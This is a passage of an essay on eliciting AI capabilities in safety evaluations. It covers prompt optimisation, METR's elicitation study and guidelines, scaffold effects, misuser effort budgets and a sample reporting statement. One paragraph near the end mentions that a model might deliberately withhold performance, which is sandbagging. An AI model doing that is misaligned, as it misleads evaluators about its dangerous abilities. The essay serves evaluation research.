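Ten iterations of rewording the notice closed two thirds of the gap between the team and the expert. Pappu and colleagues discount this gain because the new notice tells the agents to copy the expert, which leaves the discussion without a purpose. That is a reasonable criticism of the discussion, but it doesn't make the result robust to prompt optimisation. A better policy certainly exists, because a team that copied the expert's ranking exactly would close the whole gap.

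On two of the five benchmarks, GEPA returned the original notice almost unchanged. Its search used only 10 problems, so it had little chance of detecting a modest improvement. A five-point gain in accuracy would mean an average of half a problem more solved. The final test of 100 problems apparently included those 10. The overlap would inflate the optimised scores slightly, so it can't explain why the teams still fell short.

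The benchmark reference counts a problem as solved if any team member solved it alone. Picking the right member every time would normally require the answer key, but the notice named the expert for each problem. In the results reported by Pappu and colleagues, teams that received the optimised notice fell short of the reference by 3.7 to 24.2%. Their conclusion gives the shortfall for teams told who the expert was as 6.3 to 41.1%, but those figures come from teams that were not told.

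### METR's 2024 study and later evidence

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured how much extra effort could add to a model's score. It tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. A simple agent using the raw pretrained model solved 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, raised this to 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score by another 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

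METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once the developer has trained the model well. The gain it measured, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant but could still be large. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and 16 points would mean about half as many successes again. METR also could not train GPT-4 with full access to its weights, left many obvious techniques untried, and expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

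The 26-point gain is measured from a weak baseline, because METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the pretrained model, which scored 5%. Post-training may also have made success more reliable without making many new tasks possible. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretrained models with a light harness and enough attempts often solve more tasks than their post-trained versions. METR ran most of its tasks only once, but extra attempts matter for safety because someone misusing a model may be able to retry until something works.

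METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two developers' coding tools with METR's own general scaffolds. Across repeated resamples of the tasks, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant, and quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found differences of only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

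Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger differences on tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the best and worst of three scaffolds were 28 points apart with Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points apart with GPT-5.5. The 28-point difference excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but the strongest of the three Claude models gained most from a structured scaffold on the harder tasks. Part of the effect may come from the web tool, which was different in the simplest scaffold from the one in the other two.

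*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that such differences arise partly because post-training on coding tasks now teaches models some of what elaborate scaffolds used to provide, such as recovering from a failed step. If so, a small scaffold effect on one model is weak evidence that the effect will be small on a model with different training.

A modest effort can also fall far short of what a developer achieves. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents post-train small pretrained models. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1%. An evaluator who treated the agent's result as the ceiling would have underestimated the models by 28 points. METR's 8 points are therefore a poor general estimate of how much further effort can add.

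### Why safety evaluators need an upper estimate

A developer who argues that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability has to show that nobody is likely to draw that ability out. Even a carefully measured lower bound on what the model can do is not enough to show this, although it is enough to advertise the model.

Robustness is harder to show when a model has many users. If 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%. A million similar attempts could therefore still produce about 10,000 successes. Some users will also try methods that the evaluator never considered.

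METR's example guidelines for elicitation, published in March 2024, give two further reasons to look beyond the observed score. Someone may steal the model and train it further, and a developer may have tuned it to fail the evaluator's particular tasks. The guidelines ask evaluators to do the following:

1. Train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold.
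2. Run it on a development set, sort the failures by cause, and try to fix the main ones.
3. Run it on a separate test set. If a failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, apply the fix and rerun, or count the run as a success.
4. Read every remaining failed run and explain why it failed.

A refusal or a formatting error usually counts as easy to fix, while faulty reasoning about a technical concept doesn't. If a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks and refuses 15 others, the evaluator may report a score of 55, even though the model might have failed some of those 15 had it tried. Repairing failures on the test set would spoil an ordinary optimised score, but here the purpose is to avoid an underestimate.

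The guidelines also include a safety margin to cover later improvements. Evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to do better. This is probably the best practical test of robustness, because a new team brings different ideas as well as more effort. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

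An upper estimate can also depend on statements the evaluator can't check. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it judged that further development would pose low risk. It based this judgement partly on an extrapolation of its measurements over six months and partly on OpenAI's assertions, including some about elicitation.

### Matching effort to likely misusers

Under the AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol, researchers should set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage, and report both positive and negative results. They should also fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that could help. No finite experiment can try every technique, so readers need a record of what the researchers tried. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

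The protocol also links effort to the people who might misuse the model. They differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A novice with an ordinary subscription might try a few dozen prompts, while a well-funded group could build a scaffold and run it thousands of times. An evaluator with a score for each level of effort can estimate the risk from each group separately.

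The newer best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), refers evaluators to the institute's protocol for dividing the data. It asks them to record what they changed at every iteration, why, and how the results changed, including for settings they discarded. It also says that elicitation doesn't always have to aim for the upper limit, since some evaluations concern ordinary use.

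Company safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, address the same question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including whether a company's elicitation matches the effort that likely misusers would make. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, but they cover much more than elicitation. They also reflect written commitments as of December 2025, so a company may test more thoroughly than its framework promises, and may have revised the framework since.

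Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments contain phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A commitment to match the effort of a skilled group with $10,000 and a month would be much easier to check.

### Naming a relevant budget

One objection to this approach is that unlimited effort makes any score meaningless. Given enough time, someone could write every answer into the prompt or build a complete solver into the scaffold. Every model would then reach the maximum, and we would learn nothing about any of them from their scores.

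Keeping the test tasks away from the optimiser stops it from copying the answers, but does not stop someone from building a solver. Evaluators should therefore state the optimisation budget that matters for the purpose of their claim. A company choosing a model may want to know what its engineers can achieve in a week, and the score after a year of work is irrelevant to that choice. METR (2026) takes a similar view of spending on each task, holding that the raw score is enough if more spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account for the spending.

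*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* also points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much additional engineering would raise it. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test configuration.

Choosing the budget is hardest in safety work, because the evaluator has to guess who will misuse the model and many people may share what they learn. A fixed sum of money also buys more computing as prices fall, so a claim based on cost needs a date. If a model deliberately withholds performance, a flat curve does not show that more optimisation would leave the score unchanged. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that researchers have trained models to imitate a weaker model's abilities, so this is a real possibility.

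### A model reporting statement

A report on the invented model that scores 60 with a plain prompt and 70 after optimisation could state its result like this:

> Model X (version of 2 November 2026, high reasoning effort, scaffold 2.1) solved 60% of 1,000 held-out tasks with the plain prompt in the appendix. GEPA ran 20 times from that prompt, with random seeds 1 to 20, and used its full budget of 1,000 scored attempts each time. Each run took about 15 million tokens, including the calls that rewrote the prompt. The returned prompts averaged 70% on the held-out tasks, with a 95% interval of 67% to 73% covering variation between runs and tasks. No run exceeded 75%, a threshold set before the first run, so the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such run would exceed it on these tasks is 14%. A policy given the hidden facts scored 90%, so the average run closed a third of the gap between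 the plain prompt and that policy. The best possible score without those facts is unknown. These results do not cover other optimisers, starting prompts, scaffolds or models, or larger budgets.
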